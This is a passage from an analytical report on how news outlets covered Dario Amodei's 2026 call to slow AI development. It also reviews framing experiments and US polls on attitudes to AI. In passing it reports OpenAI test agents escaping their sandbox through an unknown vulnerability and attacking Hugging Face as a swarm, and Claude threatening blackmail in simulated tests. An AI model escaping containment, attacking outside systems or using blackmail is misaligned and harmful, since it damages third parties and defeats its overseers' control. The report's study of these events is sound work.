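Mentioning the botnet would have helped sceptical readers as much as worried ones. "Take over the entire internet" sounds like a film plot, and it is unclear what it would involve. A botnet is a familiar kind of crime, and readers can compare a loss of hundreds of billions of dollars with other disasters. That loss would be huge, but far short of the human extinction that Coxon had warned about four days earlier. Without those details, some readers probably imagined something worse than Amodei described, and others probably thought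 he was being silly.

Tom's Hardware gave the most exact account of the swarm, keeping the botnet in its headline and quoting the damage figure. But it wrongly reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, had recently left the company. It also said he gave a 10 per cent chance of human extinction by the end of the decade, though the quotation directly below showed that he had put it above 10 per cent "within the next decade".

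The AP kept a condition that most of the headlines dropped. It wrote that the swarm might come "without such a slowdown", which tells readers that people can still do something about it. Broadband Breakfast used the AP's second sentence as its subheading but removed those words. The condition matters to Amodei, who thinks the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI. His November follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), criticised people who think of building AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

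CBS eventually dropped the swarm from its headline and summary. The new version, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, takes its headline from an interview in which he called the speed of AI's development a "warning sign". This was closer to his first reason for writing the essay, and readers could learn something from it about the pace of progress that they could not have learned from the AP. The web address stayed the same, so people who shared the link in the morning may have sent their friends a different story from the one they had read.

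### Accounts that began with the plan

Not every outlet put the swarm near the top. Shah's Reuters report, *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*, has a plain and accurate headline. The Arizona Daily Star ran the report with a line under the headline about Coxon's claim that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That line is also accurate, but someone who read only the headline and the line might think the claim was Amodei's.

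AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) began with the call to slow down and quoted Amodei's remark that progress would still seem fast. It mentioned the swarm much later, after explaining what happened at Hugging Face, and quoted his claim directly, including "it's my worry". It left out his sentence about greater capabilities and similar misalignment, so "such a swarm" seems to mean the July agents themselves. Otherwise this is the fairest treatment of the swarm by a wire service, and it shows that an agency story did not have to open with the swarm.

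Leading with the plan also has a drawback. Income Magazine's *Şeful Anthropic cere încetinirea dezvoltării AI şi propune un plan*, a Romanian retelling of a report by the American business channel CNBC, is shorter than the AP's early version, yet it includes all three steps, the statement that slowing down does not mean stopping, and the contrast with 2023. Lack of space therefore cannot be the whole reason the AP left out the last two. But Income Magazine mentioned neither AI's ability to build the next AI nor the Hugging Face incident, so its readers might suppose that Amodei was simply responding to Coxon's resignation.

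The longer Indian accounts gave both reasons. The clearest, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models*, also reported that pacing does not mean halting, that Anthropic had had incidents of its own, and that the Hugging Face attack began in an internal OpenAI test. But where Amodei wrote that AI's ability to build its successors was the primary driver of the recent acceleration, the article described it as "partly" responsible. Few readers would notice the change, but it makes the claim much easier to accept.

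### The "joint project"

Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* got most of the essay right. It gave both reasons, reported that Amodei was not asking for a moratorium, and was one of the few articles to mention that companies would agree on limits to the growth of AI's abilities as well as on safety standards. But it described the Hugging Face incident as one AI agent misbehaving in a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face. The Indian Express similarly called it an "OpenAI-Hugging Face experiment".

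The findings by OpenAI and METR that Franzen relayed show that OpenAI was testing its own models, not taking part in a joint project, and that the models escaped through a previously unknown vulnerability in the system meant to isolate them. "An AI agent" is also wrong, because hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face.

"Experiment" is half right, because OpenAI was running a test, but Hugging Face was only the victim. "Joint project" is the worst factual error in any of these accounts, because it makes a break-in sound like a technical problem between partners. Amodei's point was that if one company's software can break into another company that has never heard of the test, anyone with a computer on the internet might be next.

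The essay probably helped to cause the mistake. Amodei called the episode "the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident", shortened it to OAI-HF, and did not explain in that passage how Hugging Face became involved. People in the industry already knew, but to anyone else, two company names joined by a hyphen look like a partnership.

### What Amodei's wording invited

Amodei put the conditions for his swarm scenario, greater capability and similar misalignment, in one sentence and the internet, the botnet and the date in the next, where only the word "such" refers back to the conditions. A reporter who quotes only the second sentence quotes him exactly but omits conditions that are essential to his meaning. They would have been much harder to omit if he had written "a more capable swarm that was just as misaligned".

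He also described the July agents vividly, calling them a "fanatically devoted collective" and writing of them "sacrificing themselves for the success of the group". OpenAI's investigation found that the agents sometimes used the words "swarm" and "collective" for themselves, but "fanatically devoted" was his own description. According to Franzen's account of METR's findings, some agents ran experiments that put their own test scores at risk because the results might help the others. "Sacrificing themselves" is a strong way to describe that.

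The AP was more careful about this than Amodei in one place and less careful in another. Near the end of the final version, Choe reported that researchers thought calling the July attack "rogue" might make AI sound too human, since the AI was working on a goal people had set. But in the second paragraph he wrote, in his own words, that powerful systems "could also go rogue".

In the X post announcing the essay, Amodei mentioned the reasons for slowing down only in general terms, followed by the three-part plan and Anthropic's promise to let evaluators in. He did not mention a swarm, a botnet or a date. The AP, Axios, CBS and Fox LA picked the swarm out of the essay themselves. That was reasonable, because the chief executive of a leading AI company had given a date, less than a year away, for a specific kind of disaster. But the outlets can fairly be criticized for leaving out the conditions,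 which would have taken about ten words to include.

The self-improvement argument, which the AP had at first left out and then put low in its story, became the main subject of Amodei's follow-up on 30 November. Amodei proposed principles for legislation, and according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026), he wanted the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait and delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of data, by at least six weeks. Reuters's headline referred to a "speed limit" on AI improving itself. Readers who knew the September essay only from the AP's early version would not have known that it had already raised this danger.

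## Experiments on how framing changes readers' views of AI

Outlets led with different parts of Amodei's essay, but comparing their stories cannot show whether the choice changed anyone's mind, because readers of different outlets may already have held different views. Researchers avoid this problem with survey experiments, in which they randomly assign people to read different texts and then ask everyone the same questions. If the answers differ by more than chance would produce, the texts are probably the reason.

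### Two kinds of framing

In the communication scholar Robert Entman's influential 1993 definition, framing means choosing what to stress in order to promote a view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it and what to do about it (quoted in Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*). A story about Amodei's essay that opens with a swarm taking over the internet presents the problem as a dangerous machine, while one that opens with the call to slow down presents it as a race between companies and immediately offers the remedy.

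Researchers use the word "framing" for two things. In equivalence framing, the texts give the same facts in different words. *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle, 2026) gives the example of saying either that a treatment saves 40 of 50 lives or that 10 of 50 people will die under it. In emphasis framing, the texts stress different facts.

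News about AI warnings mostly involves emphasis framing. The AP and AFP, for example, worked from the same essay but gave the swarm very different prominence. A few word choices are closer to equivalence framing, such as "went rogue" and "security incident" for the same attack on Hugging Face, although the phrases do not mean quite the same thing.

If people change their answers when a researcher only rewords the facts, the wording has swayed them, but people who become more worried after reading facts they did not know may simply have learned something.

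### Do catastrophe stories crowd out present harms?

Some critics of AI warnings fear that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how societies assess risk, quotes a well-known example, a Nature editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". A week after the editorial, the Washington Post quoted critics who thought people worried about an AI apocalypse were obsessed with one kind of catastrophe and ignored many others.

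Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total. One group read five items about existential risk, another read five about present harms and a third read five about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times to keep the prose similar across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years or how much they would matter.

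The existential-risk headlines made people rate AI as somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. Ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point version of the scale, the increase was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

The results on present harms were less tidy than the paper's title suggests:

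| Rating of present harms, after existential-risk headlines | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1–5) | +0.18, significant | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| Their impact if they happened (1–10) | −0.42, just short of significant after correction | +0.11, not significant |

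Only the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, with 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, supports the critics. It did not recur in the third experiment, with 4,800 Americans, which was precise enough to make a fall of that size very unlikely, judging by its reported p-value. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction became slightly more inclined to think AI could cause present harms too, which is the opposite of distraction.

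The experiments give good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make individual readers care less about bias or job losses. People in the third experiment rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing present harms, whatever they had read.

However, the critics were worried about effects on regulators and funders as well as on individual readers. Regulators have limited time and funders have limited money, so they may have to choose between problems in a way that a survey respondent does not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, makes this point. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence about individuals that leaves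 the question about institutions open.

At least up to October 2024, news coverage shows little sign that warnings of extinction crowded out AI's other risks. Allaham and colleagues found that American articles covered jobs, inequality and the environment nearly twice as often as the category that includes loss of control. This is weak evidence, because nobody can know what journalists would have written if no one had warned of extinction.

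### Human-like language and the "Doomsday" texts

Critics also worry that journalists and companies describe AI in ways that may lead readers to imagine a mind, as when a headline describes a program as thinking, wanting or going rogue. Choe reported a version of this worry near the end of the AP's final story on Amodei's essay.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions of it. Between January and May 2026 they recruited Americans with no background in computer science, and analysed answers from the 815 who passed a reading test. Four groups read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either large language models (the systems behind chatbots) or the systems that recommend products and films. The researchers had edited each set of articles into two versions,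 one with anthropomorphic language and one without. For example, they wrote in one version that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". This is close to equivalence framing, because the substance stays the same.

Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. With both subjects combined, the evidence favoured no difference between the human-like and plain versions on 12 of the 13 measures of opinion and was inconclusive on the other. On whether AI is good for society, the data were about eight times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it made some.

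A result like that could mean that wording is unimportant, or that nobody changes their mind about AI in a 40-minute study. Hou and colleagues therefore added a fifth group, which they called "Doomsday", to check that their method could detect a change at all. Its 97 members read excerpts from three real texts, which the researchers did not reword:

- an overview of catastrophic AI risks by the Center for AI Safety;
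- a 2023 New York Times story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google and warning of danger;
- Anthropic's report on simulated tests in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive.

The Doomsday readers did become more negative on two measures. Their average view of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85 on a five-point scale, and their average confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. Both averages rose slightly in the other four groups, so the Doomsday readers ended up about half a point lower than they probably would have after reading a neutral article.

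Three measures showed evidence of no change: how much responsibility readers assigned to users, how much they assigned to developers, and an overall score for whether AI will replace human workers.

Reading about AI escaping control probably made people more worried about losing control of it, relative to people who read other articles, even though their average agreement with statements on the subject fell from 3.21 to 3.07. Hou and colleagues class that change as inconclusive, but they tested only whether the group's own score had changed, and the statements were different before and after. One of the early statements was that AI systems can influence people's opinions, which is much easier to accept than one of the later ones, that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement therefore fell in all five groups. It fell by 0.14 points in the group that read about AI escaping control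 (the Doomsday group), by 0.29 and 0.41 among readers of the neutral articles on language models, and by about 0.7 among readers of the articles on recommendations.

The Doomsday readers also used more human-like language when they described a chatbot conversation afterwards. The paper calls the evidence for this strong, but the reported Bayes factor of 2.671 is below the paper's own threshold of 3 for moderate evidence.

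This experiment suggests that in coverage of AI warnings, editors' choice of facts matters more than whether they write "decides" or "outputs". It does not settle the argument over "rogue", because the human-like language it tested appeared in calm explanatory articles. In a story about an attack, calling an AI "rogue" is also a claim about why the attack happened.

### The article and the thing it describes

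Many people can recognise that an article is frightening and still not change their view of its subject. Brauner and colleagues measured both reactions in each of 1,151 participants, who matched the German working population by age and gender. Each participant read one of six invented newspaper items about robots that work alongside people in factories. The items were a few sentences long, had the same picture, and gave either good or bad news about accidents, jobs or workers' autonomy.

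The framing strongly affected how people rated the articles, accounting for about 38 per cent of the variation in the ratings taken together. Ratings differed most on whether an article was positive or negative and whether it was reassuring or frightening, and less on whether it was confusing or professional.

The framing also changed people's views of the robots, but much less, accounting for only about 5 per cent of the variation in their ratings of the robots' risks, benefits and overall value. On a seven-point scale, agreement that such robots are safe averaged 4.44 after good news and 4.20 after bad news. Agreement that they pose significant risks averaged 3.01 and 3.37. (The paper's text gives percentages for perceived risk that show the opposite pattern, apparently because they measure perceived safety.) Ratings of the robots' benefits changed least, averaging 64.8 per cent after good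 news and 62.8 per cent after bad news.

Everyone in the study read an article, so the results can't show whether the good news reassured people or the bad news alarmed them. Brauner and colleagues call their method emphasis framing, but some of the articles contradicted each other. One claimed that robots could cut serious injuries by 30 per cent, and its counterpart claimed that they could raise them by 30 per cent. A reader who believed the second claim had good reason to think robots less safe. Yet even these opposite claims barely changed people's opinions of the robots.

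Brauner and colleagues also found that bad news changed how people weighed risks against benefits. After good news, the effects of risks and benefits added up, so a large benefit could make up for a large risk. After bad news, benefits counted for less among people who saw high risks. The statistical support for this difference is modest (p = 0.023), but if it is real, an alarming story about AI might make later good news less persuasive.

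Journalists and campaigners often judge a story by the reaction to it, such as angry comments or readers who call it terrifying. This experiment suggests that such reactions can mislead, because they resemble the article ratings, which were a poor guide to how much people's opinions of the robots had changed.

### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) seems to show a much larger change. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard University based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

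Before and after the event, people used their phones to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

The median makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 per cent and 60–80 per cent, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. The median is the middle person's answer, so it can jump by 20 points when a few people near the middle move up one range. The average rose by about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

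The changes depended on how much people already knew. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to show that experts react differently, but the pattern across the whole audience is fairly clear.

The event probably caused most of the change, since little else is likely to have altered these people's views within about an hour. But some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even though their answers were anonymous, and the survey cannot distinguish them from people persuaded by the arguments. About 180 people attended, and 40 of those who answered the first survey did not answer the second. If sceptics were more likely to leave early or lose interest, the results overstate the effect.

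The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, its estimate of the risk was ten times the median AI researcher's in a 2023 survey, which used a similar question without the assumption that companies would be unimpeded. The audience also already largely agreed (93 per cent) that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

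The result therefore shows that an hour-long talk can raise the estimates of some people interested enough to attend, at least while they are still in the room. It cannot show how the talk would affect people who would never have gone, or how a headline about it would affect anyone.

### Earlier experiments

Researchers tested the framing of AI before ChatGPT existed. In March 2020 Bingaman and colleagues surveyed 1,936 US adults from a nationally representative panel. Some read a sentence suggesting that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Others read that it brought many dangers and could end humanity, and the rest read both sentences or neither.

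Support for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, averaged 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the frightening one, 2.55 after both and 2.50 after neither. Only the difference between the hopeful and frightening sentences was statistically significant, and it was small (0.17 standard deviations), so neither sentence clearly changed support compared with reading neither.

Pictures made no difference on their own but mattered in combination with the words. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the hopeful sentence with pictures of Siri and Amazon's voice assistant, and lowest (2.22) among people who saw the frightening sentence with pictures of film villains, including Skynet.

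In December 2022, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024, *Artists or art thieves?*) showed 1,035 US adults either one of four real Twitter posts about AI image generators, rather than messages written for the study, or no post. The table shows the effect on support for AI art, again on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Post | Change compared with no post |
|---|---|
| The founder of an AI company describing his AI images as real art | +0.23 |
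| An artist "extremely concerned" about a new image generator | −0.28 |
| A CNN headline about artists furious that AI had learned from their work | −0.16, not significant |
| A New York Times post giving both sides of a dispute over an art prize | −0.08, not significant |

The personal posts had clearer effects than the news organisations' posts. But the posts differed in author, pictures and wording, so Brewer and colleagues could not tell which feature mattered. None of the four posts clearly changed whether people believed that AI would take artists' jobs or steal their styles.

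Framing can also affect opinions about policy. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative information about AI's effect on the environment. The positive version made people more optimistic, less supportive of regulation, and more willing to subsidise the use of AI.

### What the experiments leave out

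The experiments used different questions and scales, but dividing each change by the length of its scale allows a rough comparison.

| Study | Comparison | Opinion measured | Change as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi, first experiment | Existential-risk headlines or none | AI's capability of causing catastrophe | 7% |
| Hou and colleagues | Before and after the Doomsday texts | AI's effect on society | 10% |
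| Brauner and colleagues | Good or bad news | Safety of robots | 6% |
| Kestin and Soares | Before and after the event | Chance of existential catastrophe | 6% |
| Bingaman and colleagues | Hopeful or frightening sentence | Support for AI | 5% |
| Brewer and colleagues | Artist's worried post or none | Support for AI art | 7% |

These are among the clearest effects in each study, and many other measures did not change. A single text usually shifts opinion only a little, so one headline about a swarm is unlikely to have transformed public opinion. Small changes could still matter if millions of people read the same story or if each person reads many like it.

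No one in these experiments read many similar stories, whereas a person who followed the news in September 2026 might have seen warnings about AI every day for two weeks. Repetition could strengthen the effect, or people could get used to the warnings and stop reacting. Brewer and colleagues note that evidence on how long framing effects last is mixed even for a single message, and that the effects they found may have been short-lived. All the experiments measured opinions soon after people read the text or heard the talk, so none can show whether a change lasted until the following week.

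Outside experiments, readers also see competing accounts, such as Fox LA's headline and then a friend's sceptical post about it. Bingaman and colleagues showed people two opposing sentences together, and Brewer and colleagues used a New York Times post that gave both sides. In both tests, opinion was about the same as with no message. This suggests that opposing frames may cancel out when people see them together, but the order may matter when they arrive days apart.

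The materials are another weakness. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines were ChatGPT's versions of real ones, and Brauner and colleagues made up their articles. Even the studies that used real texts asked people to read them, usually for money. Outside a study, people with no interest in AI can scroll past. These experiments therefore measure a text's effect on people who read it, which is probably larger than its effect on the average person who comes across it.

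Survey experiments on AI are fairly rare. They made up 12.4 per cent of the 251 studies of public attitudes reviewed in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, and almost none of the empirical work covered artificial general intelligence.

Most importantly for the awareness gap, the experiments mainly asked whether people approve of AI or fear it, and hardly ever what they think it can do. Hou and colleagues came closest, asking whether AI would be at least as good as human doctors at managing medical treatment in 10 to 20 years. Among Doomsday readers with an opinion, 35 per cent thought so before reading and 31 per cent afterwards, a difference too small to interpret. After reading about an AI system that resorted to blackmail in a test, these readers thought worse of AI's effect on society but did not clearly expect more of its abilities. A warning may therefore make people more worried about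 AI without their learning much about how capable it is.

Researchers could test this with the coverage of Amodei's essay. They could give randomly chosen people the AP's early version, its final version, AFP's report or nothing, and ask what current AI agents can do, how fast they are improving and what Amodei proposed. Asking the same people again a month later would show how much they remembered.

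## What polls show about opinion before and after the warnings

In an experiment, researchers can compare people who read a warning with people who did not. Pollsters in September 2026 had no such comparison group because most Americans had already heard about the warnings. To show that opinion had changed, they needed earlier answers to the same question.

Four national US polls on AI came out within a month of Amodei's essay. The research firm Public First ran one for Politico, and Blaze Media reported the results in *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). YouGov did the interviews for the poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Ipsos ran one for Reuters, whose story The Straits Times published as *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, ran the fourth, and the Los Angeles Times published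 the AP's story as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

| Poll | Sample and dates | A main result | Earlier figure given with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 2,064 adults, 13–15 September | 48% want a pause in AI development | None |
| CBS News/YouGov | 2,051 adults, 16–18 September | Americans want to slow AI but not stop it | None |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 1,277 adults, 17–20 September | 39% think AI's effect on society is negative | 36% in August |
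| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | 64% think AI is developing too fast | None |

### A rise of three points

Since March 2026, Reuters/Ipsos has asked Americans to describe AI's current effect on society. In September, 39 per cent called it negative, the highest share so far. Reuters reported this as a rise from August, but the increase is small enough to be chance.

Even if nobody changed their mind, two random samples would give slightly different results. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. It depends on the two percentages and the two sample sizes:

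√(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,215 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points

The 3-point rise is therefore about 1.6 standard errors. If opinion had not moved, a difference at least that large, up or down, would turn up about one time in eight. Statisticians usually want about two standard errors before they treat a change as real. Rounding adds more doubt, because the unrounded rise in the samples could be anything from 2 to 4 points.

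The calculation uses a sample size of 1,215, which is a guess because Ipsos ran three polls for Reuters around August and Reuters could have meant any of them. Ipsos' *Americans continue to expect extended U.S. military involvement in Iran* (2026) gives that figure for the poll of 21–24 August. The poll a week later had 1,167 people, according to Ipsos' *Cost of living remains top of mind for voters* (2026), and using that figure would barely change the result. The third poll, which ran from 29 July to 3 August and was published by Ipsos on 3 August, had 4,505. If the 36 per cent came from that poll, the rise would be about 1.9 standard errors, which is still borderline.

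A longer comparison gives a clearer result. The negative share was 35 per cent in Ipsos' May poll and 34 per cent in its June poll. It rose 5 points from June to September, about 2.6 standard errors, which is hard to explain by chance, although starting from the lowest of these readings makes the rise look larger. But those three months also included the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's admissions about its own models and an election campaign with fierce arguments over data centres. Americans probably became more negative about AI over the summer, but the poll cannot show that the September warnings were the reason.

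Reuters also seems to have misdescribed the people who chose neither "positive" nor "negative". It reported that 11 per cent called AI's effect positive and that the rest "were not sure or did not answer the question". The May and June questionnaires had no "not sure" option, but they did offer "mix of positive and negative", which 54 per cent chose in May and 53 per cent in June. Only 2 per cent skipped the question. If Ipsos used the same options in September, about half the sample thought AI was doing both good and harm.

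### What happens without a middle option

In October Ipsos used the same panel for a poll by ABC News and the Washington Post. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported that 57 per cent thought AI was bad for society and 42 per cent thought it was good.

The October poll had no middle option, so people with mixed feelings had to choose. Between September and October, the "bad" share rose 18 points, from 39 to 57 per cent, while the "good" share rose 31 points, from 11 to 42 per cent. The increase in "bad" answers therefore does not show that opinion collapsed in a month. Most people in the middle apparently leaned towards "good", at least when they had to choose.

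Either poll could support a gloomy headline or a fairly relaxed one. Neither poll is wrong, but they measure different things, and showing a trend requires a comparison with an earlier poll that used the same answer options.

### Opinion before September

Several long-running polls show that Americans were already growing more negative about AI before the warnings. In an annual survey by Bentley University and Gallup (2026), the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026. A journalist who compared a September poll with one from 2025 would have found a large increase and might have attributed it to Amodei or Coxon, although it had happened months earlier.

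Other measures moved the same way. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, a report on an August 2026 survey, found that the share of respondents who felt angry about AI had risen from 19 to 30 per cent since late 2024. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 64 per cent of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in education, up from 54 per cent a year earlier. In August 2025, 67 per cent already thought that AI would have consequences people could not control, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025).

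Some measures hardly moved. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 50 per cent a year earlier and 51 per cent in 2024. Another 37 per cent chose the middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", so people could have become gloomier without changing their answer.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, asked about AI's effect on the country twice before the warnings. In February and March, 42 per cent of respondents expected a negative effect. In June and July, 39 per cent did, and 1,241 of the 1,320 respondents to that second survey had also taken part in the first. This 3-point fall is unlikely to have made news, though it is the same size as the rise Reuters reported in September.

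### Is AI moving too fast?

AP-NORC found in October that 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slowly. The AP gave no earlier figure, but other pollsters had asked almost the same question. The share who thought AI was moving too fast was 63 per cent in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 71 per cent in early May, according to YouGov (2026).

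These figures give no sign that the warnings made more people think AI was moving too fast. The share who thought so may even have fallen. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16 per cent did. Among the rest, 75 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly, compared with about 65 per cent in the AP-NORC poll, where almost everyone picked one of the three speeds. The comparison is rough, because the pollsters drew different samples and worded their questions differently.

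The gap between the parties may have changed more than the national figure. In a YouGov poll that ended on 1 June, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's October poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and only about half of Republicans thought so. Donald Trump publicly opposed a slowdown between the two polls, and some Republicans may have followed him. This is a guess based on two different pollsters, but it would explain how the national figure could stay flat while opinion in both parties moved.

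"Too fast" is also a judgement about speed, not an estimate of it. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, told the AP that AI "progresses fast on its own" and that the speed did not bother her. The awareness gap concerns beliefs about how quickly AI is improving, and she and a worried Democrat might agree completely about that.

### Slowing, pausing and stopping

Americans told pollsters they wanted slower AI development long before Amodei said the same. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported a 2023 poll of 1,001 voters by YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reported a poll by Axios and Harris, and Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported the network's own poll of 1,001 voters in December 2025. The table compares these polls with the September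 ones.

| Poll | Choice offered | For slowing, caution or a pause | For the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | Slow AI down or speed it up | 72% | 8% |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Get AI right even if slower, or go fast despite mistakes | 77% | 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful approach, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
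| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Slowing AI would be a good thing or a bad thing | 55% | 13% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Develop AI safely and responsibly, or stay ahead of the world | 73% | 23% |
| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | Pause AI development or carry on | 48% | 31% |

Support for slowing down AI was high both before and after the warnings, and these polls don't show that the warnings raised it. It was 72 per cent in the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll and 55 per cent in the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, by which time the heads of the AI companies had come to support slowing down too. The real fall was probably smaller, because about a third of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents called slowing neither good nor bad, whereas the Axios Harris and Fox polls had almost no undecided respondents. Among respondents who took a side, support was 90 per cent in the AI Policy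 Institute poll and 81 per cent in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, close to the 77 and 80 per cent in the Axios Harris and Fox polls.

A pause was less popular than slowing down. Support was only 7 points lower, but opposition was more than twice as high. Two different firms asked the two questions, so the word "pause" may not explain the whole difference. A Future of Life Institute (2025) survey is better evidence because it asked the same people about both. Nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until it was proven safe. The institute has campaigned for a pause since 2023, and "until it is proven safe" is an easy condition to agree with. This may be why its survey found support for a pause well above the 48 per cent in Politico's poll.

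The CBS poll also found more support for slowing AI than for stopping it. So when a summary of the AP's story said Amodei had "urged a pause", it attributed to him a less popular proposal than the one he had made.

"Safely and responsibly" is the hardest option in the table to reject, since few people want AI developed dangerously and irresponsibly. The Reuters/Ipsos respondents preferred it to staying ahead by 73 to 23 per cent, but at least 18 per cent of respondents chose safety without calling a slowdown a good thing. Some may think companies can be careful without being slower, and others may not have decided. Citing the 73 per cent as support for Amodei's plan therefore counts people who did not endorse it.

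Blaze Media sorted respondents to Politico's poll by how they voted in 2024 and reported that 16 per cent of those on the right and 13 per cent of those on the left did not know whether AI development should pause, compared with 22 per cent of all adults. People in neither group, many of whom presumably did not vote, must therefore have been much more likely to be undecided than people in either group.

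### How many people expect extinction?

Blaze Media's report on the Politico poll began with the finding that more than half of Americans believe AI could wipe out humanity. In the poll, 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly do so, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. The total is 63 per cent with the last group and 37 per cent without it, and "moderate" could mean anything from real fear to reluctance to rule the possibility out.

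Politico published no earlier results for this question, and the closest comparable polls suggest different trends. In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61 per cent said AI could threaten civilisation (Reuters, *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say*, 2023). Compared with that, Politico's 63 per cent looks like no change in three years. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters, completed on 3 June, in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Compared with that, Politico's 37 per cent looks like a sharp rise. In the October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 33 per cent saw a high risk of extinction, which falls in between.

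The polls used different wording ("could", "likely" and "high risk"), and some sampled registered voters while others sampled all adults, so they cannot show whether the warnings made extinction seem more likely. They do show that a large minority thought it was likely before Coxon or Amodei published anything about it that September.

Jain's survey also shows that such an answer may have little bearing on what people do. Only 6 per cent of voters put AI among their two most important issues. Nearly everyone who thought extinction was likely left AI off that list, and they made up a quarter of all voters. Perhaps they thought nothing could be done, or perhaps they held the opinion only loosely, since someone who really expected AI to kill them would probably have ranked it above the price of petrol.

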